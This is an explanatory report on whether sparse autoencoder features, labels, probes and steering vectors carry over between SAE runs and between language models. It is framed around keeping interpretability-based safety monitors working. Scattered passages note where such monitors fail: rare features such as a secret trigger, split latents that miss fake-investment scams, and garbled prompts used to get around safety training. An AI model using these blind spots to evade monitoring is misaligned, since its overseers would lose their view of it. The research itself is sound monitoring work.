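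Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token. Earlier studies found that small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents, so agreement depends heavily on the SAE's design.

Comparisons between models need a baseline for how much SAEs differ when only the seed changes. If a team trains a new SAE on a fine-tuned model and finds counterparts for only 40% of the old latents, the new seed alone could explain the missing 60%. Conversely, a shared seed can make SAEs match better. Google's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope suite started from the same seed, so good matches within that suite may come partly from the shared starting weights.

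### Which latents disappear

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent in one SAE, they measured the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average share was about 75%, higher than on Pythia, perhaps because the dictionaries were half the size and matching used only the decoder. Many latents reappeared in almost every SAE, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were near the average.

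The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones. Labels for unstable latents mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, against 11.3% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. Labels for broad, common concepts therefore have a better chance of surviving. Unstable latents could still matter for safety, because rare concepts such as a secret trigger have little effect on average loss.

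Although the unstable latents didn't reappear individually, as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three latents in one SAE have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another have

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3).

Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the SAEs share none of these latents. A label such as "kinds of punctuation" might still apply to the whole group, even though the labels of the individual latents no longer apply.

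### Is there a correct dictionary to find?

Better training could solve the problem if every model had one correct dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) doubt that SAEs can find such a dictionary. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether smaller GPT-2 SAEs miss information by adding latents from larger ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE must have lacked the information they carried. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest latents in an SAE with 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 on text where the "make sure" latent was active and 2.70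 elsewhere. Other latents improved the reconstruction only when they replaced similar ones in the smaller SAE, because they mostly repeated what it already represented.

Larger dictionaries fill such gaps, but they also combine concepts. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. If it has a latent for every combination, it needs nine, but only one is active, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in an SAE with 49,152 latents by training a second SAE on its decoder directions. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many of the breakdowns are approximate. Still, a label from one dictionary can correspond to part of a latent, or to several latents,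 in a dictionary of a different width.

### More stable dictionaries

Even without a correct dictionary, researchers can aim for a reproducible one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did comparably well on standard tests. The training made some of its latents less stable again, which suggests unstable directions help with reconstruction. The method also multiplies the compute, because it needs several SAEs to produce one. The study held the model fixed, so it doesn't establish that the dictionary would stay stable after fine-tuning.

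More training data also helps, but latents take longer to become reproducible than reconstruction takes to become good. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on reduced data with references trained on 500 million tokens. The results for Gemma 2 2B include BatchTopK, a version of TopK that sets the number of active latents for a whole batch of tokens:

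| Training tokens | BatchTopK: encoder and decoder agree on a partner | BatchTopK: shared at 0.7 | ReLU: encoder and decoder agree on a partner | ReLU: shared at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to the reference. A team that retrains from scratch on that few tokens could therefore get a dictionary that reconstructs well but has few of the old latents. The runs probably began from the same weights, since both latents have the same index number in two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe. Different seeds might further lower the shares of old latents that reappear.

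### What similar feature spaces imply

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) matched latents by their activity, because separately trained models use different coordinates. They ran both models on the same text and paired each latent with the one in the other SAE whose activity correlated most closely with its own across tokens. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose top tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

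The team then compared the overall arrangement of the remaining latents' decoder directions in the two spaces, using two measures. SVCCA finds the linear combinations of coordinates that line up best between the spaces and averages their correlations. RSA measures whether latents that are far apart in one space are also far apart in the other. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

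The high SVCCA score suggests that a linear map could carry some directions from one model to the other. It doesn't show that any particular latent has a counterpart, because it summarises the overall arrangement of the latents and leaves out the roughly 80% of pairs that the team discarded. The low RSA score suggests that the distances between individual latents differ considerably. Good matches between latents don't guarantee similar spaces either. Lan and colleagues found sets of pairs with an average activity correlation of about 0.6 and an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

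Their comparison of the base and chat versions of the first Gemma 2B is more encouraging. About half the pairs passed the filters, and the SVCCA score was 0.84. The base SAE failed completely when researchers applied it to this same chat model. Even when an old dictionary is useless on a new model, many of its labeled features may have counterparts in a new dictionary.

### Moving a label to a new latent

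A team that wants to carry over its labels can match latents by decoder direction or by activity on shared text. Comparing directions needs no text and little compute, but both SAEs must use the same coordinates. This is true of two SAEs on one model, and roughly true after light fine-tuning. Comparing activity also works between separately trained models if they split text into the same tokens, but it needs plenty of text. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would be active only two or three times in the 22,500 tokens that Lan and colleagues used for the Gemma models. The methods usually agree when the directions are close. For GPT-2 latents with a similarity above 0.5, Leask and colleagues found that similarity of direction explained 87% of the variation in similarity of activity.

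Suppose an old SAE has a latent labelled "online scams" with the direction (1, 0, 0), and another labelled "contract law" with the direction (0, 1, 0). A new SAE for the same model has four latents, and the team sets a threshold of 0.7:

| New latent | Direction | Similarity to "online scams" | Similarity to "contract law" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0, 0.96, 0.28) | 0 | 0.96 | Contract law |
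| 5 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | Part of online scams |
| 9 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | Part of online scams |
| 11 | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0 | 0.28 | Needs a new label |

"Contract law" has one clear counterpart, but "online scams" has split in two. Suppose phishing emails give the activation (4, 0, 3) and fake investment offers give (4, 0, −3). Each encoder row equals its latent's direction, and a latent is active only if its score is above 3. The old scam latent has the value 4 on both kinds of text. On a phishing email, latent 5 has the value 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, while latent 9 scores 1.4 and is inactive. On an investment offer, the two latents swap scores.

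A one-to-one matching would give the label to just one of these latents. If the team chose latent 5, its scam monitor would still detect phishing but miss every fake investment offer. To catch both, the monitor must raise an alarm when either latent is active. To handle splits like this, Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents above the threshold and treat each connected group as a unit.

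The right similarity threshold depends on the purpose. Thresholds of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope were used to predict whether a latent would improve reconstruction. For labels, 0.4 looks too low. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a latent for medical words was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code, with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. A pair above 0.8 had nearly identical labels, both about comparative adjectives and adverbs.

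If only the SAE has changed, the team could also keep the old scam latent as a separate detector. Its encoder row, bias and threshold still work on the model's activations, and its decoder direction steers the model as before. This is practical for a short list of validated latents, but it wouldn't help interpret the rest of the new dictionary.

### Writing new labels automatically

Old labels may not be worth transferring after retraining. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inspected 200 random latents from a 262,000-latent Gemma Scope 2 SAE for the largest Gemma 3 chat model. Only 45 had a coherent pattern in their top-activating passages, and Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of those, or 11.5% of the sample. This is one SAE at one layer, but it suggests that teams should keep the labels people have checked and consider replacing the rest.

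Automatic labelling usually starts from each latent's top passages, but SAEVerbalizer needs only the decoder direction. It adds this direction to a language model's activations at the end of a fixed prompt, and the model completes the sentence "The target concept is:". The addition is

h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

where h is the original activation, v̂ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, n̄ is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α is 0.2. The researchers fine-tuned the layers after this point on up to 48,000 latents with labels that had passed an automatic quality filter. Training on just 1,500 labels achieved much of the final accuracy.

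To reuse the verbalizer on a smaller model's SAE, Meng and colleagues fitted an affine map between the two models' activations and applied its matrix to the decoder directions. The scores give the percentage of unseen latents for which a language model judged that the new label agreed with Neuronpedia's:

| SAE | Verbalizer | Random latents, filtered labels | Random latents, stricter filter | Low-numbered latents, stricter filter |
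|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, layer 16, 262,000 latents | Trained on this SAE | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |
| 27B, layer 16, 65,000 latents | Same verbalizer, unchanged | 64.4% | 65.9% | 56.5% |
| 1B, layer 7 | Trained on this SAE | 17.6% | 14.7% | 35.5% |
| 1B, layer 7 | 27B verbalizer with map | 18.2% | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| 4B, layer 9 | Trained on this SAE | 37.6% | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| 4B, layer 9 | 27B verbalizer with map | 32.8% | 32.1% | 49.0% |

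The transfer to another dictionary for the same model is impressive because it needed no new labels or training. The transfer between models needed no labels on the smaller model, but most of the labels it produced for random latents disagreed with the reference.

Even these scores overstate how accurate the labels are. The test latents had all passed the quality filter, which most latents in the manual sample would probably have failed. The judge also accepted labels that were broader or narrower than the reference, so "animals" would count as correct for a latent about dogs. The researchers used the low-numbered latents to choose the best version of each map, which favours the mapped verbalizers in the last column. Somebody would still have to read the passages and repeat the steering test for any latent that a monitor depends on. All the models in these tests belong to the Gemma 3 family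 and share a tokenizer, so the results don't show how well an old verbalizer would label the SAEs of a new generation of models.

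## Can a sparse autoencoder be mapped onto a different model?

Researchers can convert an SAE for use on a different model with the same kind of affine map that Meng and colleagues used to label a smaller model's latents. In the main experiments, which paired smaller and larger models from the same family, the converted SAE explained only 48% to 61% of the variance in the larger model's activations. It was more useful as a starting point for training, which took 30% to 50% less compute than starting from random values, not counting the compute used to train the smaller model's SAE.

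### Fitting the map and converting the SAE

The technique behind this is called model stitching. It relies on the two affine maps from the opening section, x_A ≈ T x_B + c and x_B ≈ S x_A + e, which a researcher fits to the activations of models A and B on the same text. To use A's SAE on B, convert B's activation to A's coordinates, apply the SAE, and convert the reconstruction back. The first two steps give the latents' values:

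f = σ(W_enc (T x_B + c) + b_enc) = σ((W_enc T) x_B + (W_enc c + b_enc))

The third step gives the reconstruction:

x̂_B = S (W_dec f + b_dec) + e = (S W_dec) f + (S b_dec + e)

The right-hand sides have the form of an ordinary SAE, so a single SAE with the bracketed terms as its weights and biases can perform all three steps. Each latent keeps its index, and the thresholds stay the same.

An SAE converted from a smaller model can't represent every dimension of a larger model's activations. Suppose A's activations have two numbers and B's have three, T drops the third number, and S puts a zero in its place. If A's SAE is perfect, the converted SAE turns (3, 4, 2) into (3, 4, 0), which misses 4 of the 29 units of squared length. A different S wouldn't help, because its outputs would still lie on a plane in B's three-dimensional space. A Gemma 2 2B activation has 2,304 numbers and a Gemma 2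 9B activation has 3,584, so an SAE converted from the smaller model leaves out about a third of the larger model's dimensions.

### Three pairs of models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (NeurIPS 2025), Chen and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They picked a layer in each smaller model and paired it with the layer of the larger model that had the highest SVCCA score. They fitted both maps on 180,000 passages of web text by minimising the squared error in each direction, with an added penalty if mapping an activation to the other model and back didn't return the original.

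Chen and colleagues first tested the maps by starting a computation in one model and finishing it in the other. GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium has a loss of 2.77. Going from small to medium gave a loss of 3.08, so the larger model's later layers brought no benefit. For Gemma, going from 2B to 9B gave a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model alone, which means the typical probability of the right token was 60% lower. They describe the stitched models' predictions as close to the originals, which seems generous for the Gemma pair.

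The converted SAEs, without any further training, compare with the originals as follows:

| SAE converted from → to | FVU, original | FVU, converted | Added loss, original | Added loss, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M → 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Converting GPT-2 medium's activations to GPT-2 small's coordinates and back adds only 0.04 to the loss, so the maps lose very little. But with the SAE in between, the added loss is 0.96. One possible explanation is that the penalty on round trips trained the maps to store the larger model's extra information in directions that GPT-2 small hardly uses. An SAE trained on GPT-2 small would probably not have learned those directions, so it would discard the information stored there.

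### What the 50% saving includes

Chen and colleagues then continued training the converted SAE on Pythia-160M. It reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than an SAE trained from random values. This comparison includes the compute for fitting the maps, which was about 1% of a full SAE run, but not the compute for training the smaller model's SAE or collecting activations from the two models.

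The smaller model's SAE makes a large difference. By the paper's estimates, a 32,768-latent SAE takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for Pythia-70M and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for Pythia-160M. (At six FLOP per weight per token, both figures look ten times too low for the stated 4 billion tokens, but the ratio between them is right.) If the larger model's SAE costs 100 units from scratch, the smaller one's costs about 68:

| What the researcher has and wants | From scratch | With conversion | Change |
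|---|---|---|---|
| Has the smaller model's SAE, wants the larger one's | 100 | 50–70 | 30–50% less |
| Has neither, wants both | 168 | 118–138 | 18–30% less |
| Has neither, wants only the larger one's | 100 | 118–138 | 18–38% more |

Conversion therefore makes sense when somebody has already published an SAE for the smaller model, or when a team wants SAEs for both models anyway. Even then, it saves at most half. In the Mistral experiment, a warm start within one model's lineage needed 160 times fewer tokens than training from scratch, though the resulting SAE didn't quite match one trained that way.

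The saving may also shrink in longer runs. Chen and colleagues fitted a curve of the form error = K × compute^(−β) to each set of training runs. For Pythia, β was 0.14 when training started from a converted SAE and 0.16 when it started from random values. For GPT-2, the values were 0.10 and 0.15. The error falls more slowly from a converted SAE, so an SAE trained from random values should eventually catch up, but the fits are too rough to tell when. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more compute than it saved.

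The latents' directions rotated less during training when it started from a converted SAE than when it started from random values, so some of the old labels probably still apply. The converted SAEs also inherited the original's dead latents.

### Which features transfer

To see which latents kept their role, the team separated those that respond to sentence structure from those that respond to meaning. They had a language model rewrite each sentence five times with the same grammar but different content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering pets, for example. Latents active on the original and all five rewrites counted as structural, and the rest as semantic. The team then measured how closely each latent's contribution to predicting the next token correlated between the two models.

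Structural latents, such as one for words that follow "the", transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that structural latents have an advantage because they are active more often, so the map's training error depends more on them. This is a problem for safety work, because the important concepts there are usually semantic and often rare.

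A latent can also have an additional effect in the new model. One latent in GPT-2 small makes an attention head less active. After conversion it did the same in GPT-2 medium, but it also made a different head more active.

### Moving a probe or a steering vector

Probes need only the map from the new model to the old one. If a probe for A computes w·x_A + b, substituting T x_B + c gives

(Tᵀw)·x_B + (w·c + b)

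which is a probe for B. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M and used them on Pythia-160M, on eight yes-or-no classification datasets. Probes on the full activations did about as well as probes trained on the larger model directly. Probes on a few selected SAE latents did worse, especially on datasets about code and language identification, but retraining them on the same converted latents almost closed the gap.

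A steering vector v for A becomes S v in B. The constant e drops out because a steering vector is the difference between two average activations, and e is the same in both. The team used such vectors to make the Gemma 2 models answer in one of 20 European languages when the prompt hadn't asked for it. The table gives the share of answers in the target language:

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
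|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Average of all 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

The 9B averages make transfer look better than it was, because the model's own vectors mostly failed for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. The paper doesn't explain why. Greek and Czech are more informative, because the 9B model's own vectors worked for those languages and the transferred ones didn't.

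Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the mostly English collection used to fit the maps, so fitting them on multilingual text might help. The same weakness probably affects chat models. The team got weaker results when it transferred vectors for following formatting instructions between the Gemma 2 chat models, and it suspects this is because the maps had never been trained on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. A company that wants to move a monitor to a new chat model should fit its map on conversations in that model's format.

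### Searching a new model with an old dictionary

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, use a map to avoid giving the new model an SAE at all. Their reference is a labelled Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran Gemma and a range of unrelated models, including GPT-2, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 500,000 sentences. For each sentence, they kept the highest value of each latent in Gemma and of each neuron (or residual stream coordinate) in the new model. They then fitted a matrix R by minimising

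‖X − F Rᵀ‖², subject to R Rᵀ = I

where X holds the new model's values and F the latents' values. The constraint lets R rotate the space but not stretch it, a method called orthogonal Procrustes.

To look for deception in Llama, a researcher would make a list q with a 1 for every Gemma latent labelled as deception and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying R by q, after some rescaling, gives a score for each of Llama's neurons. The researcher could then examine the neurons with the highest scores, and could also use the whole list of scores as a steering vector.

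The approach works well for steering. Puri and colleagues compared steering vectors mapped from Gemma to Llama with vectors computed in Llama itself, across five layers of the Llama chat model. Of the answers that wouldn't have mentioned the target concept without steering, 32% mentioned it with the mapped vectors and 38% with Llama's own. Both figures use whichever steering strength worked best, and the judge checked only for the concept, so answers that no longer made sense could count as successes. The ten concepts were everyday topics such as gardening and video games.

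The team searched for 454 Llama neurons with reliable labels, and the right neuron nearly always ranked first, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 (1 is perfect). But they report that a random ranking would score 0.015, which is the value for 454 candidates. The test therefore seems to have ranked each neuron against only the other 453, rather than all of the roughly 14,000 in the layer. A harder test used 100 random Gemma latents and checked whether the mapped version of each latent gave the highest ranks to the sentences on which the latent was active. Average precision was between 0.36 and 0.49, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.046.

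Puri and colleagues estimate that the method makes interpreting a new model 10 to 100 times cheaper. This is plausible because the method uses 500,000 sentences, or about 15 million tokens, while training an SAE usually takes billions. But the result only lets researchers look up concepts already in Gemma's dictionary. It doesn't reconstruct the new model's activations, so researchers can't use reconstruction error to tell whether it misses concepts.

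### Why would a linear map work?

All these methods assume that different models represent the same inputs in linearly related ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues make the best-known general argument for something like this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They propose that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reason that few representations can support many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves models fewer ways to differ, and that larger models are more likely to find the best representation.

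The evidence comes from comparing which inputs each model represents as similar. This is measured by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both models and checking how much the two sets overlap. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones had more overlap with one another. When language models were given captions and vision models were given the matching pictures, the language models that were better at predicting text also had more overlap with the vision models.

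Nearest-neighbour agreement is weaker than what an SAE needs, because two models can agree on every input's nearest neighbours even when no affine map takes one space onto the other. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also points out that the link between capability and similarity holds only for the nearest-neighbour measure. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) implies that some of the apparent convergence may come from chance correlations.

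*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects the idea that they converge on an external truth. Alignment alone is enough to map an artifact from one model to another. There is good evidence that representations align on ordinary text. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five models of about a billion parameters, which separate groups had trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of their last layers was between 0.61 and 0.84 for matched texts and about 0.18 for unmatched texts.

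*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that similarity between models' representations was highest on natural sentences and much lower on lists of words (0.38) and lists of made-up words (0.31). A map fitted on ordinary prose may therefore be least reliable on the garbled prompts that people sometimes use to get around a model's safety training.

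A successful stitch doesn't prove that two models hold the same information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu successfully stitched image classifiers to models trained for entirely different tasks, and even to clustered random noise. Researchers should therefore test a converted latent on examples of its concept, even if the stitched model predicts text well.

### Which pairs of models align?

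In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps between the final activations of 34 pairs of chat models. In each pair, one model processed the prompt, and the other model's last matrix turned the mapped activation into the next token. Language models scored the answers out of 10. The larger models scored about 6.5 to 7 on their own.

| Model that processes the prompt → model that picks the token | Tokens that match | Score |
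|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen2.5 14B | 100% | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Llama 3 8B | 93% | 4.5 |
| Mistral Nemo → Qwen2.5 14B | 67% | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → Mistral Nemo | 67% | 1.9 |
| Mistral Nemo → Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B → Llama 3 8B | 100% | 1.8 |

Among pairs of larger models, the share of matching tokens correlated strongly with the score (0.90). It doesn't fully explain the results, since Mistral Nemo and Qwen2.5 14B worked in one direction and failed in the other. Models below 2 billion parameters failed whenever they were the first model in a pair, even when the second was from the same family.

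Mapping from a stronger model to a weaker one worked better than the reverse. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 70% alone and 69% when mapped through the last matrix of Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama model scored 42% alone and 28% through Qwen's matrix, where guessing would give 25%. Chen and colleagues' stitched models also lost more going from small to large. This is a drawback for reuse because a successor model is usually stronger, and the converted decoder depends on the map from the old model to the new one.

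Gorbett and Jana also tried maps at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. These maps all scored 0%, and Gorbett and Jana conclude that models align only in the last one or two layers. But they seem to have passed the mapped activations straight to the last matrix, skipping the remaining layers. Even a perfect map would probably fail that test, because a model's own middle activations need further processing before they can be turned into tokens. Chen and colleagues ran the remaining layers and got usable predictions from maps about three-quarters of the way through their models.

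### Tokenizers, depth and size

If two models split text into different tokens, there is no obvious way to pair their activations. One might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and the other into "unhapp" and "iness". Gorbett and Jana pair each token with the first token in the other model that ends at the same character or later. This would pair "un" with "unhapp", whose activation reflects more of the word. Puri and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping one value per sentence, but then they can't tell which word activated a latent. Chen and colleagues used only models that share a tokenizer.

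When two models have different numbers of layers, mapping between them requires a search for the layers that match best. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42, which gives 1,092 possible layer pairs. Scoring them all takes little compute, but mapping a whole suite of autoencoders would require two separate maps for each layer. If a successor model spreads one old layer's computation over several new layers, even the best match could be poor.

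The largest model Chen and colleagues converted an SAE to has 9 billion parameters, and the largest that Gorbett and Jana mapped has 32 billion. The leading models of 2026 are probably far larger, though their developers rarely publish the sizes. More capable models might have representations that are easier to align, as Huh and colleagues would expect, but a small model's SAE would also cover less of what a much larger model represents.

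None of these studies converted an SAE from one generation of a model to the next, which is what a developer with SAEs for an older model would want to do. Gemma would be a good test because both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have full suites of SAEs. A researcher could convert a Gemma 2 SAE and compare it with the one that McDougall and colleagues trained for Gemma 3. Google changed the tokenizer between the two generations, so the test would also show how much a tokenizer change matters.

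## Can one dictionary serve many models?

Ten models form 90 ordered pairs, and each pair needs its own map. Some researchers have therefore trained one dictionary for several models at once, so that a latent has the same meaning in all of them and needs labeling only once. This works reasonably well for models included in the training from the start. Adding a later model is harder, because retraining the dictionary to fit it can invalidate the labels for all the others. The most developed solution so far freezes a shared space and fits only the new model to it, but it has worked only on fairly small models, most of them closely related to models already in the space.

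### Three designs

Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder can have a separate encoder and decoder for each model instead of each layer. Its latents then depend on every model's activations, so a company using it to monitor a new model would have to keep the old one running too.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained the first crosscoders for pairs of language models with different architectures. The crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had 131,072 latents and was trained on 100 million pairs of middle-layer activations. To test whether the shared latents matched across the two models, they took a steering vector that makes Llama sycophantic and found the latents whose Llama directions were closest to it. They then averaged the same latents' Qwen directions, giving the closest matches more weight. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic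 in much the same way.

The crosscoder's bias towards shared latents matters to auditors, who usually want to know what is unique to a new model. To counter this bias, Jiralerspong and Bricken made 5% of the latents exclusive to one model or the other. Among these, they found several latents for pro-China narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. With an ordinary crosscoder, they found only one broad latent of this kind, for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

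*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains a joint dictionary, called a USAE, for several models. Each training step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model and uses the resulting latents to reconstruct the activations of every model. After training, each encoder works alone, so only one model needs to be running. The paper tests this design only on the last layer of three vision models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier). The joint dictionary explained 77%, 61% and 59% of the variance, compared with about 80%, 70% and 70% for separate SAEs. Only 23% to 38% of its latents had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.5) in a separate SAE for the same model. Some of that mismatch would appear between any two training runs, but most labels from existing SAEs still wouldn't carry over to a joint dictionary.

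A USAE doesn't force two models to use the same latents for the same input. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) does, by adding up each latent's scores across all the models and keeping the latents with the highest totals. Suppose three latents score (5, 4, 0) in one model and (0, 4, 5) in another, and only one may be active. Selecting separately for each model would activate the first latent in one and the third in the other. The totals are (5, 8, 5), so both models use the second latent.

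Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the labels of the images that most activated each latent in each model. SPARC scored 0.80 out of 1, and a USAE scored 0.22. Part of that lead comes from SPARC's design, because a latent can't activate for any model unless the totals have selected it for all of them. SPARC also shares the crosscoder's drawback that every model has to process the input. The team tested SPARC on image encoders and on text encoders, which turn a passage into a single vector. It hasn't been tried on models that generate text.

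### Training cost and the problem of adding a model

The designs differ in how many times they run an encoder or decoder on each batch. For M models:

| Design | Passes per training step | 3 models | 10 models | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 2M | 6 | 20 | Language models, two at a time |
| USAE | 1 + M | 4 | 11 | Three vision models |
| SPARC | M + M² | 12 | 110 | Up to ten image and text encoders |

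A USAE uses the least compute per step, but each step updates only the encoder and decoder of the model selected for that step. To update every model's pair as often as SPARC does, a USAE needs M steps for each SPARC step, or M × (1 + M) = M + M² passes, the same number as SPARC. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues argue that this amount of compute is tolerable anyway. With stored activations and 8,192 latents, SPARC took under 25 minutes on one H100 graphics card for three encoders and about two hours for ten.

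These designs save work in labelling and comparison, but they don't save compute, because separate SAEs of the same size also need 2M passes. Lindsey and colleagues made the same point about compute for dictionaries shared across layers, and found that at large budgets a crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as separate SAEs to reach the same loss.

Adding models to a joint dictionary can also make it worse for the models already in it. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues went from three encoders to ten, the share of variance SPARC explained fell from 69% to 38% for DINOv2 and from 66% to 56% for CLIP's image encoder. It rose from 73% to 79% for CLIP's text encoder, probably because several of the added models were also text encoders. Thasarathan and colleagues report that training became more sensitive to its settings as they added models, so they had to search for good settings.

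The more serious problem is that all three designs train the dictionary on a fixed set of models. If a developer retrains it to include a successor, the latents can change for every model, so people have to recheck the old labels. The developer could instead freeze the dictionary and fit only an encoder and decoder for the successor, but none of these studies tested that.

### The Universal Activation Bus

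Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, build their method around freezing. Their Universal Activation Bus is a shared space of 3,072 numbers that isn't itself sparse. Each model has an adapter that writes to the space and another that reads from it, and researchers can train probes or an SAE on the space itself. It works as follows:

1. Find matching positions. The team uses only points in a text where all the source models have a token boundary. At each point, they record every model's activation halfway through its layers.

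2. Normalise the activations. For model m, they compute N_m(h) = W_m (h − μ_m)/σ_m, where μ_m and σ_m are each coordinate's mean and standard deviation. The matrix W_m then removes the correlations between coordinates and gives every direction roughly the same variance.

3. Write to the shared space. A linear adapter A_m^enc converts the result to 3,072 numbers, and a small network Φ_in, the same for all models, produces the shared vector z_m = Φ_in(A_m^enc N_m(h)).

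4. Read from the shared space. A second shared network, a second adapter and the inverse of the normalisation turn a shared vector back into an activation for model n: ĥ_n = N_n⁻¹(A_n^dec Φ_out(z)). If z came from another model, this translates between the two.

Training minimises three terms:

loss = self-reconstruction + cross-reconstruction + 0.1 × contrastive loss

The first is the error after mapping a model's activation into the space and back, and the second is the error after mapping it through the space to another model's activation. The contrastive loss is low when two models' vectors for the same text are more similar than their vectors for different texts. The team trained the bus on 1.42 million positions from Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B, using mostly web text.

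They then froze everything. To add a model u, they measure its normalisation and train only its two adapters, with the loss

self-reconstruction + ‖z_u − c‖²

where c is the average of the four source models' vectors for the same text. This requires no labels, and it can't disturb existing tools because nothing they depend on changes. For OLMo 2 7B, the model that the team added this way in the main tests, the adapters have about 25 million weights. An SAE for OLMo with 32,768 latents would have about 268 million.

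### What worked on OLMo

The simplest test is retrieval. The researchers take OLMo's shared vector for a text, find the most similar vector from another model among 3,600 texts, and count how often it belongs to the same text. OLMo's adapters reached 88% to 90% after training on 3,000 matched positions and 99.6% after training on 10,000. Using 100,000 did not materially improve the result. The team normally uses about 200,000 activations for the normalisation, so the total amount of data may exceed 10,000 positions, but it is still tiny compared with the billions of tokens used to train a published SAE.

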